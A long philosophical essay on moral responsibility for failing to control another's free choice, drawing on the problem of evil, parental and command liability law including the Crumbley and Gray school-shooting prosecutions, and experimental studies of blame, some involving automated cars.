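William Hasker objects that if God stopped people from ever seriously hurting anyone, God would be running a "moral kindergarten" in which they could do no worse than squabble over toys. In *Sixteen Contributors* (2021), Sterba answers with a story about a bystander who could stop kidnappers from taking a small boy but does nothing. Miles away, the police stop the car because of a broken tail light and free the boy, who is terrified but alive. In this way, God would prevent the murder but leave the bystander responsible for the boy's terror. Sterba adds that he thinks God should prevent the terror too, so the story is more a concession to Hasker than a description of what Sterba believes a good God would do.

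Oliveira (2022), in *Defending the Free Will Defense*, argues that Sterba and Plantinga mean different things by "significant freedom". Sterba means protection from harms such as assault, while Plantinga means the power to choose between right and wrong. Oliveira also thinks Sterba compares the wrong things. The philosopher David Lewis imagined God telling a prisoner in the Gulag that freeing him would have made Stalin's freedom less significant. Oliveira denies that Plantinga has to value Stalin's freedom above the prisoner's. If God intervened, other people would face different situations and make different free choices, and the whole world might turn out worse.

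Sterba could answer that God might also block the serious harms that followed from those later choices, which would not require anyone to choose well. Oliveira, who is not a believer, thinks Plantinga's claims are false and insists only that they are possible. Their possibility may be enough to defend the consistency of belief in God, but it would not help the mother. Anyone who lets a harm happen can say that preventing it might have led to something worse, so she would need evidence that it would have.

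Other replies resemble the claim that it was not the mother's place to intervene. Janusz Salamon holds that God has given humanity complete sovereignty over the world, and can do so only by never preventing evil. Sterba objects that when one group murders another, the two groups are not exercising sovereignty together. *How Did Evil Come into the World?* (2023) also suggests that creation may have limited what God can do afterwards. *What Can God Do?* (2022) defends Sterba by arguing that God can and should prevent any evil.

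Richard Swinburne argues in *Could a Good God Permit So Much Suffering?*, his debate with Sterba, that God has a right to let people suffer. He thinks that parents and the state, as our great benefactors, may let us suffer when this is necessary for some good to ourselves or others. God is a far greater benefactor, so he may permit far more suffering if there is no other logically possible way to secure very great goods. Swinburne also values "very serious free will", which includes the freedom to do dreadful things, and he thinks it good for victims to be "of use" to others. Ekstrom finds this abhorrent when the victims have been enslaved or tortured. Coetsee (2022), in *In Answer to the Pauline Principle*, suggests that victims might reasonably consent to their suffering. Such consent would answer Sterba's requirement about goods that people would prefer not to have, but a neighbour whose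 window is broken has not consented to it.

Ekstrom agrees with Sterba that God and the world's evils are incompatible but asks why God would let anyone form the intention to torture. Unlike a state, which has to take people as they are, God decides what they are like. Sterba replies that God owes people nothing before he creates them. Ekstrom's question still shows that making kinder people differs from changing cruel people later, because making kinder people would not override anyone's existing character.

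### The shutter, the wrist and the wish

The mother could save the window in several ways. If she presses a button that closes a shutter over it, the boy still decides to throw and does throw, and the neighbour can blame him for trying. If she catches his wrist, he has decided to throw but cannot. If she hypnotises him so that he no longer wants to throw, she takes away the decision, and he deserves no credit for leaving the window alone.

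"The choice was his to make" is therefore a serious objection to hypnotizing him, a weak one to catching his wrist, and hardly an objection to closing the shutter. A mother may have good reason not to control her son's mind, but that doesn't explain why she let the stone reach the window when she could have caught his wrist or closed the shutter.

Blocking the effects of a person's choice can still be disrespectful when those effects concern that person's own life. Suppose the mother signs for the restaurant and then secretly pays people to eat there every night. Her son has made his choice and acted on it, but he wrongly believes that his restaurant is successful. Unlike the boy, who has no claim to a broken window, the son has a claim to the real results of his own venture.

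How often a controller blocks effects also matters, as does whether people know about it. A mother who closes one shutter on one afternoon leaves children able to choose to break a window. If shutters closed in front of every stone, children would soon find out, and nobody could seriously intend to break one. This is the best part of Hasker's objection, because a God who reliably blocked every serious harm might eventually leave people unable even to choose to cause one.

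Not every attempt to change a person's choice takes that choice away. If the mother calls out, "Put that down, she's been ill," she may change her son's mind, but she does it by giving him a reason, and he can still ignore her. So even if she was right not to touch him, respect for his choice did not require her to keep quiet.

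## Parent-and-child cases and the legal duty to control

The mother in the garden is a natural test case, because nearly everyone has lived under a parent's power and many people have held it. But the case can also mislead us. A parent can usually stop her child, has a duty to do so, and has spent years shaping him. The child is still learning to take responsibility for what he does. When we blame the mother for the window, we may be reacting to any of these facts, so our verdict may not apply to someone who has only the power to control another.

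We can separate them by changing one feature of the story at a time, starting from the case of the idle mother and her twelve-year-old. The table gives the most likely verdict for each version, though some verdicts are debatable.

| What changes | The son | The person who could stop him | What explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (he is twelve) | To blame, though less than an adult | To blame | He knew better, and she had a duty and an easy way to carry it out |
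| He is four | Hardly to blame, if at all | To blame | Blame requires some grasp of why the act is wrong |
| He is ten | Partly to blame | To blame | Understanding usually comes before self-restraint |
| He is sixteen | Nearly as much to blame as an adult | Less to blame | Her authority over him is shrinking |
| He is thirty | Fully to blame | Hardly more to blame than any onlooker | Her duty as a parent has ended |
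| A stranger watches instead | No change | Unneighbourly at worst | Power alone creates little duty when only a window is at stake |
| A babysitter watches instead | No change | To blame | She has taken charge of him, though she had no part in raising him |
| Only a grip on his wrist would work | No change | To blame | A parent may take hold of a child to protect other people's property |
| Only a hidden device that runs his body would work | No change | Not to blame for leaving it off | She has no right to use that means to save a window |
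| She has no reason to know he is there | No change | Not to blame | She had no reason to act |
| She taught him to despise the neighbour | To blame, perhaps slightly less | More to blame | She answers for the teaching as well as for standing still |

The verdict on the son stays the same if we change only who is watching, her means of controlling him, or what she knows. He doesn't know about her and she does nothing, so his reasons and options don't change.

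### His age and her authority

Changing the son's age changes both his capacity to judge what he is doing and his mother's authority over him. These normally change together, but they have separate effects. Suppose the son is thirty, has the understanding of a four-year-old, and lives with his mother, who looks after him. He is no more to blame than a small boy would be, and she still has a duty to stop him. A ten-year-old who reasons about right and wrong as well as most adults may deserve nearly as much blame as an adult, but his mother should still take the stone from him, partly because everyone else in the street leaves that to her.

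Capacity also has several parts, which develop at different speeds. At four, the boy might put the stone down for a biscuit but not because the neighbour would be upset. At ten, he understands why he shouldn't break her window but may still throw the stone before he has thought it through. At sixteen, he can usually stop himself, though perhaps not with three friends watching. Fischer's test was whether a person would act differently if he had good reason to. As the boy grows up, he responds to more reasons, so it makes sense to blame him gradually more. The criminal law has to set a fixed age instead, which is ten in England and Wales and twelve in Scotland.

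The four-year-old's mother is to blame because she was the only person there who understood what was about to happen, not because she inherits blame that would otherwise have been her son's.

### Her part in who he is

Horstkötter (2017), in *Raising self-controlled children*, asks whether parents have a responsibility to teach self-control. She cites studies that followed people for 15 to 30 years and found that preschoolers who were less impulsive and had longer attention spans became, on average, healthier and wealthier adults who committed fewer crimes. Self-control can also improve with training. A mother might conclude that she should teach her son self-control, perhaps with a trick like the one in a famous experiment, where young children found it easier to leave a marshmallow uneaten if they imagined it as a cloud.

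Horstkötter thinks this is only part of a parent's task. She argues that such research is about *controlled* behaviour and largely ignores the "self" in self-control. A boy could learn to suppress his impulses very well and use that discipline for whatever goal someone else gave him. She concludes that parents should also help a child develop a self that sets its own goals, reflects on them and treats them as reasons for acting.

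This helps distinguish ordinary parents from the planners of Walden Two, or the community that trained Professor Plum to be selfish. All of them shape a child before he can resist. But a parent who follows Horstkötter's advice gives her son his first values along with the ability to reject them, and so gradually loses control over what he will want. If the mother raised her son this way, his decision to throw the stone is his own despite her influence, but if she trained him only to obey, he has a better claim to be excused.

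She also has to answer for her part in his upbringing. If she had spent years sneering about the neighbour in front of him, she would be partly at fault for the window even if she had been at work when he broke it. A grandfather in another town who had done the same would also be partly at fault, although he could not have stopped the throw. A babysitter on her first afternoon has a duty to stop the boy but had no part in shaping his character.

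### A grown son and a device

Suppose now that the son is thirty, sane, and living in another town. His mother has a hidden device that shows her what he is doing and would let her control his body. She would never use it to control him, whatever he chose. One evening she sees him throw a stone through the window of a man who owes him money, and she does not intervene.

She has far more power over him now than she had in the garden, where he might have dodged her. Yet few people would blame her for leaving the device off, and most would be appalled if she had taken over a grown man's body to save a pane of glass. If power were what made her responsible, she would be more to blame now than she was then. He is no longer a child and she no longer has authority over him, so only her power remains, and it hardly counts against her. In the garden, then, we were mostly blaming her for neglecting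 a parent's duty.

If her son were about to stab the man and only the device could stop him, it would be hard to defend her for only watching. But her duty to use the device would be the one anyone has when they can easily save a life, and a technician who had found the device in a drawer would have it too.

On the republican view, she ought to get rid of the device. If she destroys it on Monday and he stabs someone on Tuesday, she can truthfully say that she no longer had the power to control him and had no right to keep it. If she had saved the device for emergencies, as a critic might say she should have, she could have recognised an emergency only by watching him constantly. A duty to prevent every serious wrong he might do would then become a duty to spy on him for life.

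The son is as responsible for the broken window as any other adult would be, since his mother never used the device.

### The parent's duty in American law

Under the common law, people generally have no duty to control anyone else. Open Casebook's *Duty to Control Others* gives an exception for people in certain special relationships, such as an adult and a minor. A stranger who watches the boy throw therefore normally owes the neighbour no duty to stop him.

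American courts often take the parent's duty from the Restatement of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, sets out the law on civil wrongs. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Dortman v. Lester* (1968) quotes section 316 of the Second Restatement in full. A parent breaches the duty if:

1. her child is a minor;
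2. she knows, or has reason to know, that she is able to control him;
3. she knows, or should know, that control is necessary and that she has an opportunity to exercise it; and
4. she fails to take reasonable care to stop him from intentionally harming others or creating an unreasonable risk of bodily harm.

These elements closely match what mattered in the variations. The mother in the garden seems to meet all of them, assuming that breaking the neighbour's window counts as harming her. A mother who had no reason to think her son was outside does not meet the third. Under the rule, a mother who wrongly believes she could stop her son is not liable for failing to use an ability she lacked, because nobody can know, or have reason to know, something false. Fischer reached much the same result about John and the sharks.

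William Prosser, a legal scholar quoted in the California Court of Appeal's *Poncher v. Brackett* (1966), connected the duty to the parent's "special power of control" over the child. The word "special" is important because the mother with the device has more power than any ordinary parent but no parental duty. Ordinary parents differ from her because other people recognise their right to use their power and rely on them to use it.

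In the Michigan case, an eighteen-year-old, then legally a minor, drove into the back of a car and injured a woman in it. She sued his father for letting him drive even though the father knew his son was a bad driver. The judges allowed the claim to go ahead by four votes to three. The majority quoted a textbook's view that such a parent is liable "for his own wrong" and not for the child's. The dissenters accepted the general principles but pointed out that the son held a licence and owned the car jointly with his mother, and that the father had no legal means of taking it away. In effect, they doubted that the father had the power the claim required.

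Section 41 of the Third Restatement (2012) replaces several of the older rules. It requires parents of dependent children to take reasonable care about the risks those children pose to others, and it places similar duties on employers, custodians and mental-health professionals. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) traces the part about parents to section 316 and criticises the new rules on duties to act as considerably broader than the old, though it mainly criticises other sections.

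A parent's duty generally ends when the child grows up. In *Burke v. Wilson*, a Vermont judge wrote that parents have no special relationship with their adult children, even if they give them housing or money. In *Kuligoski v. Brattleboro Retreat* (2016), a man with a psychotic disorder, almost certainly an adult, seriously injured a workman about three months after leaving a psychiatric hospital. He had been living with his parents. Another court had already dismissed a suit against them, but the Vermont Supreme Court allowed claims that the hospital and a clinic should have warned the parents how dangerous he was. So professionals may owe a duty concerning an adult patient because of their knowledge and position.

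### Paying without being at fault

Under *vicarious liability*, one person is legally responsible for another's wrong even if she did nothing wrong. An employer who carefully chose and trained a driver may still have to pay if the driver hits someone while working. Havern, in *A New Way to Punish Parents*, gives deterrence and compensation for victims as the usual reasons for vicarious liability. He explains that the common law did not make parents pay for a child's wrongs merely because they were the parents.

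Legislatures have created limited exceptions for parents. One statute, quoted by the South Dakota Supreme Court, lets a victim recover up to $1,500 and court costs from the parents of a minor who lives with them and does damage maliciously and wilfully. If the garden were in South Dakota, the neighbour might get the price of her window from the mother even if the mother had been at work and had told the boy that morning to stay away from stones. In California, victims can avoid the caps on such claims by showing that the parent's own negligence was a cause of the harm, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Bad parenting does not always equal tort liability*.

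Some lawyers prefer to find the parent at fault even in these cases. In *Williams v. City of Baton Rouge*, a Louisiana court quotes the French jurist Marcel Planiol, who thought that parents held liable for a minor's act are really liable for their own failure to supervise the child strictly enough. This fits the mother who stood and watched, but it fits the mother who was at work only if we assume that a well-supervised child never causes damage.

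### The parents of two school shooters

Criminal courts have usually been slower than civil courts to punish parents for what their children do. Havern describes two older methods. Prosecutors could charge a parent with a minor offence, such as contributing to a child's delinquency, or treat her as an accomplice to the child's crime. In December 2021, Michigan prosecutors tried an approach between these two.

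The month before, a fifteen-year-old had shot dead four students at Oxford High School. Prosecutors charged each of his parents, James and Jennifer Crumbley, with four counts of involuntary manslaughter, which does not require intent to kill. The case against them, as Michigan Public (2024) summarises it, was that they had ignored their son's mental health needs, bought him a gun as a gift and failed to secure it. Before the shooting, his school discovered that he had drawn pictures of a gun.

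The Crumbleys argued before trial that nobody could reasonably have foreseen their son's attack. Three appeal judges unanimously rejected this argument, Law & Crime reports. According to Michigan Public's *Parents of Oxford High School shooter will go to trial* (2023), the judges reasoned that the murders would not have happened if the parents had not bought the gun, or if they had taken him home after staff found the drawings. Court TV's *Judge upholds James and Jennifer Crumbley’s convictions* reports that separate juries convicted both parents in 2024 and that each received a sentence of ten to fifteen years.

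In September 2024, Colin Gray's fourteen-year-old son killed two students and two teachers at Apalachee High School in Georgia with a rifle Gray had given him for Christmas. Prosecutors said Gray bought it months after police had warned him to restrict the boy's access to guns (Manins, 2026, *Apalachee High School shooter’s father seeks new trial in his novel case*). Jurors saw photographs of unsecured guns and ammunition in a bedroom closet (Levenson, Rosales and Sayers, 2026, *His son was just sentenced to life without parole*). Gray's estranged wife testified that their son obviously needed professional help and that her husband "just didn't want to deal with it". The defence replied that Gray had been trying to get his son treatment and knew nothing of the boy's plans.

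In March 2026, the jury convicted Gray of second-degree murder for the students' deaths, involuntary manslaughter for the teachers', and other charges, including cruelty to children. The murder charges rested on criminal negligence, so prosecutors did not have to show that he wanted anyone to die. In July, Judge Nicholas Primm sentenced him to fifteen years. According to WSB-TV's *Apalachee school shooting*, the judge went through what Gray could have done, noting that he owned gun locks and could have taken the ammunition out of the house.

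Unlike the idle mother, who gave her son nothing, these parents had given a troubled boy a gun. A closer comparison would be a mother who buys her son a catapult after the neighbour has complained about stones, and leaves it on his bed. But she watches the window break, whereas the parents were elsewhere, and the charges did not require them to know about the attack. *Father of Georgia school shooter sentenced to 15 years in prison* (Levenson, Rosales and Sayers, 2026) reports that Primm told Gray his lack of "actual knowledge" mattered. The parents' chances to prevent the killings came earlier, when they could still have locked up the guns or declined to buy them.

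Appeals may still change these results. Michigan Public (2025) reports that a judge refused the Crumbleys new trials in June 2025, rejecting their complaint that prosecutors hid agreements with key witnesses. That July, the state's highest court refused to release Jennifer Crumbley while she appealed, according to Michigan Public's *MI Supreme Court denies Jennifer Crumbley release request* (2025). She has since asked the Michigan Court of Appeals to acquit her. In September 2026, CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court orders new review* mentioned that both parents had appellate lawyers but gave no outcome for either. Gray asked for a new trial in August 2026. If he appeals, the case will go straight to the Georgia Supreme Court, according to The Georgia Sun's *Father of Apalachee school shooter gets 15 years in jail*.

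Prosecutions after other kinds of death may be harder to win. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Grosse Pointe mother appeals dismissal of involuntary manslaughter case* that a Michigan judge dismissed an involuntary manslaughter case against the mother of a teenage driver who killed an eighteen-year-old in 2023. The victim's mother is appealing.

### An adult for one purpose and a child for another

Both sons are serving life sentences without parole. In her appeal, Jennifer Crumbley objects that prosecutors charged her son as an adult while charging her with "failing to control her minor child", according to CBS News' *Jennifer Crumbley asks appeals court to throw out her involuntary manslaughter convictions*. The objection is that she cannot be held responsible for him if he was mature enough to bear full responsibility himself.

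A prosecutor can reply that a boy can be tried as an adult and still count as a minor in his parents' case. The court's decision to try him as an adult is about how to hold him to account, and it doesn't settle who was in charge of him at home. A fifteen-year-old may fully understand murder and still live under his parents' authority, with no lawful access to a gun except through them. Blame does not come in a fixed amount, so finding him guilty leaves open whether his mother is guilty too. A strict version of the autonomy doctrine would clear her because he acted freely, but the Michigan judges declined to treat his act that way before trial.

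The objection is more persuasive about how harshly courts should punish the sons. Gray's prosecutor told the judge that the father "is the reason" his son would spend the rest of his life in prison. If the father's failures explain so much, it is fair to ask why the boy did not get a lighter sentence. The Michigan Supreme Court has ordered another look at the Oxford shooter's life sentence, but a shorter sentence for him would not change his parents' guilt.

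Jennifer Crumbley also says she had no legal duty to prevent her son's intentional crimes. Section 316 expressly covers intentional harm, and Michigan's highest court relied on it in 1968. But that case was a claim for damages, and a defendant facing prison can reasonably demand a clearer rule. Havern points out that punishment deters people only if they know what conduct will bring charges.

Gray's lawyer asked the judge to sentence him "for what he did, not what his son did". Brian Neill, a legal scholar whom Havern cites, similarly argued in 2000 that parental responsibility laws are unjust unless they punish parents for their own misbehaviour. Havern thinks retribution can justify these prosecutions in limited circumstances, such as when the parent recognises the risk and chooses to ignore it. On this approach, Gray has a case to answer because he himself bought the rifle after the warning.

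It is harder to say whether the four deaths count as part of his own conduct. Another father might ignore the same warning, buy the same rifle and leave it in the same closet, and have a son who never takes it out. That father would probably never be prosecuted. Although one father has gone to prison for fifteen years, anyone who thinks luck cannot affect blame will say the two are equally to blame.

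### Commanders and soldiers

Officers can also be guilty of failing to control their subordinates, who are adults, so childhood is not a factor in these cases. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if the crimes resulted from his failure to control those forces properly. He must also have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing crimes or about to, and have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or punish the crimes. The test of knowledge is stricter for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

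The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Official rank is not enough to prove this ability, nor is it required. The dissenters in the Michigan driving case had a similar worry about a father who had the title of parent but no means of taking away his son's car.

These tests respond partly to what many regard as an injustice. In 1945, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control Japanese troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. His lawyers argued that the American attack had cut him off from many of his units and that he did not know what they were doing. By contrast, in 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, whose troops had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic. They thought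 the trial judges had not properly considered the limits on what a commander could do from another country.

A soldier who murders a prisoner is no less guilty because his commander is also guilty, just as the mother's fault does not reduce her son's. Military command also shows that power over adults can bring a heavy duty. An army gives an officer armed men and the authority to discipline them, but nobody gave the mother of the thirty-year-old charge of him, so she has no comparable duty.

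A commander who learns of a crime too late to prevent it must still deal with the culprits. The mother who was indoors seems to have a similar duty. She did nothing wrong by failing to stop the throw, but once she finds out, she should send her son next door to apologise.

### How far the law is a guide to blame

Judges have decided many more cases of this kind than philosophers have invented, and have had to answer to real people. When the rules for families and armies both require control, knowledge and an opportunity to act, that is some evidence that these matter morally. A rule is weaker evidence when judges or legislators had another reason for it. South Dakota's $1,500 limit on parents' liability protects parents from ruin and gives victims some compensation, but it doesn't measure how much a parent is to blame. A fixed age of majority spares courts from assessing each teenager's maturity,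 even though people mature gradually.

A person can be blameworthy even without a legal duty to act. Suppose a mother in Vermont hears her thirty-year-old son say that he will burn down the neighbour's house that night, with the neighbour inside. She believes him and does nothing. Even if a court would not hold her liable, the neighbour would be right to blame her, because a telephone call might have stopped her son.

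## What people judge in experiments

Many of the arguments about the mother and her son depend on what "most people" would say, and philosophers have often guessed what that is. Researchers have since put related cases to thousands of people. Participants usually read a vignette, a short invented story, and then judge how responsible each character is.

### The guard who stole a car

*Frankfurt and the folk* (Miller and Feltz 2011) gave people stories like Frankfurt's. In one vignette, which Cova reprints, Mr Green wants a security guard named Mr Jones to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight on 7 October. Neuroscientists have secretly put a device in Jones's brain. At exactly midnight, it will send impulses certain to make him decide to steal the car. But Jones decides to steal it on his own at that moment, so the impulses have no effect.

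In two studies, Miller and Feltz found that participants judged agents who lacked alternatives to be morally responsible, blameworthy and at fault. Cova adds that people's judgements about Jones did not depend on whether they thought he could have done otherwise.

Cova then gave the same vignette to 200 people. Of these, 179 agreed both that Jones could not have avoided stealing the car at midnight and that he could not have done anything else just then. Cova analysed only the answers of these 179 people, 163 of whom (91 per cent) said that Jones was morally responsible.

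Frankfurt argued by comparing Jones with a man nobody was watching. Cova asked participants whether they had made a similar comparison. Of the 82 who said yes, 94 per cent held Jones responsible, as did 89 per cent of the other 97. The difference was not statistically significant. Participants mostly explained their answers by saying that Jones had made a choice, that he had acted on his own, or that nothing had forced him. Hardly anyone mentioned that he would have done the same without Mr Green.

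So Frankfurt's verdict on Jones seems to be common outside philosophy. But a yes-or-no question cannot show whether people think Jones is *less* responsible than an ordinary thief. The device is also actually used in this case. It fires at midnight and fails only because Jones has already made the decision himself.

The answers also don't settle the dispute between Frankfurt and Robinson about why it matters that Jones acted on his own. A participant can agree that Jones was bound to steal the car and still think he did not have to steal it of his own accord.

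Two other studies come closer to the case of an agent who could control another but does not. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports a 2014 finding by Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter that people distinguish actual manipulation from the mere possibility of it. In a 2012 study by Sripada, participants read about a man who kills a woman. They thought he had less free will and responsibility if an evil scientist had manipulated him than if the scientist had planned to but never did.

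These results suggest that people care whether a controller actually interferes. To find out whether people think an unused power makes any difference, researchers would also need a version of the story without a scientist.

### A pill in the coffee

Murray and Lombrozo wanted to know why people excuse someone whom another person has manipulated. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

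The researchers used six stories with the same structure. In one, Cedric is having breakfast in Manhattan when a tourist drops a pill from the top of a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone. He jumps up and deliberately knocks the table into Cedric, who falls, hits his head and dies, just as the tourist planned. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the cup, and the coffee splashes onto the businessman, who would rather kill someone than get scalded.

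Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each character was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death. Murray and Lombrozo averaged the four ratings into one score. Across the six stories, people in the businessman's position scored 5.74 when the first cause was something like a pigeon and 3.52 when it was a manipulator. Their rating for free will alone fell further, from 5.62 to 2.64.

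A tourist with a mind-altering pill differs from a pigeon in many ways, so the later experiments added the differences one at a time. The second person's score did not change significantly when the first cause was human, acted deliberately or foresaw what the second person would do, if that alone was added, but three other features lowered it. The table gives the average scores when the second person intended the death.

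| What the first person did | Second person's score without this | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to make the second person act, and did not merely foresee it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Also intended the death | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Also bypassed the second person's reasoning, for example with a drug, instead of changing his surroundings | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect, and only bypassing brought the score below 4, the midpoint of the scale. This gives some support to philosophers who say that manipulation excuses people when it bypasses their ability to reason about what they want.

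The manipulator's intentions also seem to matter. Murray and Lombrozo summarise a 2015 study by Phillips and Shaw about workers who attack a village. Participants blamed the workers less if their government had intentionally manipulated them into attacking than if it had influenced them unintentionally, or if its influence had worked in a way it had not planned.

Murray and Lombrozo explain these results by how firmly an outcome depends on each person's intentions. An outcome that someone intends would often have happened even if circumstances had been different. For example, Romeo will find a way round a wall that keeps him from Juliet, whereas iron filings will not find a way round a barrier that keeps them from a magnet. The more firmly a death depends on the tourist's plan, the less it depends on what the businessman wants. Phillips and Shaw give a similar explanation.

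This account does not easily explain people's judgments about Jones. Green's device ensures that Jones will steal the car whatever he wants, so the theft depends much more firmly on Green's plan than on Jones's wishes. Yet nine in ten of the people whose answers Cova analysed held Jones responsible. Perhaps people care mainly about how the theft actually came about, or perhaps they think the device reduces his responsibility, but not enough to make them answer "no". Asking about Jones on a seven-point scale would help to decide between these explanations.

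### What this means for Professor Plum

Murray and Lombrozo think their results undermine the argument that if manipulated people are not responsible, neither is anyone in a deterministic world. People excuse someone if a manipulator has bypassed his reasoning, but determinism does not in itself bypass anyone's reasoning. So if the manipulation in the argument involves bypassing, it differs relevantly from determinism, and if it does not, people tend to hold the manipulated person responsible.

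In 2013, Feltz tested Pereboom's four stories about Professor Plum. According to Murray and Lombrozo, participants' ratings differed across all four. Participants tended to excuse Plum only when someone had deliberately and directly manipulated him, and they excused him less when a brain tumour had the same effect as a manipulator. So people may care who or what changed Plum, as well as whether the change bypassed his reasoning.

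Pereboom could reply that he wants people to compare the four cases and explain why any difference should matter, and that he was never predicting how they would rate each case separately. People often treat two cases differently before considering whether they can justify it.

The results have some weaknesses. A score of 3.63 is only just below the midpoint, so people did not firmly deny that the second person was responsible. Murray and Lombrozo excluded about a quarter of participants, mostly for failing a comprehension question or sharing an IP address with someone else. They acknowledge that it was hard to match the stories closely without making them implausible. The businessman who kills to avoid a splash of coffee, for example, is not a typical murderer.

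### The driver who did not take over

One large set of experiments on failing to override another agent involves cars. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with two drivers. The main driver drives, while the second monitors the main driver and has to intervene after an error. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

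In the most relevant story, the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian. The second driver could swerve into an empty lane but does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver's blame on a separate 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also rated how much each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. When a driver was a machine, some participants rated the car itself and others rated the company that made it.

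The table gives the estimated effect of being human rather than a machine, and of being the second driver rather than the main one. A negative number means a lower rating.

| Study | Participants | Human rather than machine | Second driver rather than main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | +16.9 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 382 | +17.5 | −6.8 |
| 3: a choice between killing five people and killing one | 389 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
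| 4: a mock news report | 375 | +10.7 | −0.1 |
| 5: a mock news report, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | +2.6 | +1.4 |

The paper is best known for finding that people blame humans more than machines when both make mistakes. That happened in all five studies, but the difference was under three points in the largest and most representative one. The last column, which is more relevant to unused power, shows that in most of the studies the driver who failed to intervene got almost the same rating as the driver who was steering.

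By contrast, people put most of the blame on a controller who intervenes wrongly. In one story, the main driver is on a safe course, but the second driver takes over and hits the pedestrian. In Study 1, the main driver got a blame rating of about 20, and the second driver's rating was about 64 points higher.

The second driver who does nothing is more like a babysitter than a passer-by, because watching the road is the second driver's job. The main driver also makes a mistake, whereas the boy knows he is doing wrong. So these studies cannot show whether people would blame someone equally for failing to stop another person's free and deliberate act.

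Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the power itself in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. They found that people blame a human more for a machine's mistake if she had the option of taking control, even if she had no time or ability to use it. Their scenarios involved self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and financial planning, according to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*.

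This result is surprising because a person without time to take over cannot prevent the mistake. She is like John on the beach when sharks make a rescue impossible, except that John could still be at fault for not trying. Perhaps participants assumed that anyone with a manual mode has a duty to keep watch. They may also have confused having the option in theory with being able to use it.

### An experiment about the window

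None of the vignettes described here involves a parent who fails to stop a child, and none tests the effect of a power that its holder would never use. A direct test could give three groups the same story about the boy and the stone, changing only the mother's role. In one version she is out. In another she watches but would let him do whatever he chose, and in the third she watches but would seize his arm and swing it if he changed his mind.

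Participants would rate the boy's responsibility and freedom, and say whether he could have put the stone down. If the earlier arguments about unused power are right, their ratings of him should be the same whether his mother is out or watching without stepping in. Their ratings of her would probably differ between the two cases, because she has a chance to stop him only if she is watching.

The researchers would need to check that participants believed the story. Many people might find it hard to accept that a mother who sees her son about to break a window would certainly do nothing. They might assume that she would have shouted at the last moment, and so judge a different case from the one described. The story would also have to say that the boy doesn't know she is there.

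### Blame on separate scales

How researchers ask may affect whether ordinary people agree with Zimmerman that blame does not come in a fixed amount. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises research by Joo on wrongdoing that involves AI systems. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed the company involved less when they had to divide blame between the company and the AI, but not when they rated each separately.

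Participants who are asked to divide blame have to share out a fixed total. If they give the mother 40 per cent, they can give her son no more than 60, so their answers cannot show that they think her guilt reduces his.

However, people sometimes rate one agent lower when another seems more responsible, even if they rate the two on separate scales. In Study 2 by Awad and colleagues, participants rated a machine 75.6 for failing to swerve when it drove alone, but 59.5 when a human second driver also failed to intervene. Murray and Lombrozo found a similar effect in the other direction, on ratings of a manipulator. When he wanted to fluster someone and foresaw a death without intending it, participants rated him 5.13 if the other person intended the death and 5.74 if that person only foresaw it. Yet the other person's intentions could not have affected what the manipulator had already done.

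Even so, the total blame was not fixed. The human second driver in Study 2 got an estimated 68, so the two drivers together got far more blame than the machine that drove alone. People apparently blamed one agent somewhat less when another was also at fault, but still blamed both heavily.

Zimmerman may still be right. Participants may have thought that a supervised machine was entitled to take less care, which would make it less at fault in its own right. The manipulator case is harder to explain this way, and Zimmerman would probably say that the ratings reflect a habit of treating blame as a fixed amount to be divided.

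### Are common intuitions evidence?

Suppose nearly everyone agrees that Jones is responsible for stealing the car. Philosophers disagree about whether their agreement is a reason to believe that he is.

Weigel (2009), in *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay*, defends surveys by pointing out that philosophers already make claims about what ordinary people think, but without testing them. Kimbrough notes that people who think responsibility is incompatible with determinism generally insist that common sense supports them. If they use common sense as evidence, they can hardly ignore a survey that contradicts them.

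Cova adds that philosophers often reject a general theory because of their intuitions about a particular case. Robert Nozick, for example, imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Many philosophers reject the view that only pleasure matters because they think it would be a mistake to plug into the machine for life. If that argument is respectable, Cova sees no reason to dismiss the intuition that Jones is responsible.

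We may also have a special reason to take ordinary views about responsibility seriously. Strawson closely connects responsibility to resentment and gratitude, which everyone feels. Anyone proposing a theory that excused nearly everyone we resent would need to explain why it was still a theory of responsibility.

People can agree about a moral question and still be wrong. For much of history, many people saw nothing wrong with owning slaves. Mackiewicz (2023) describes experiments suggesting that ordinary people's judgements about puzzling cases depend significantly on irrelevant factors. The ratings Murray and Lombrozo collected also varied between stories with the same structure.

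Some philosophers reply that their own intuitions are more reliable because they have practised thinking about such cases. Mackiewicz calls this the expertise defence and notes that existing tests compare different groups at one time. Such a comparison cannot show that training changed philosophers' judgements, even if they differ from other people's, because people who already thought that way may have been more likely to become philosophers. Expertise would not settle the case of Jones, because experts disagree about him.

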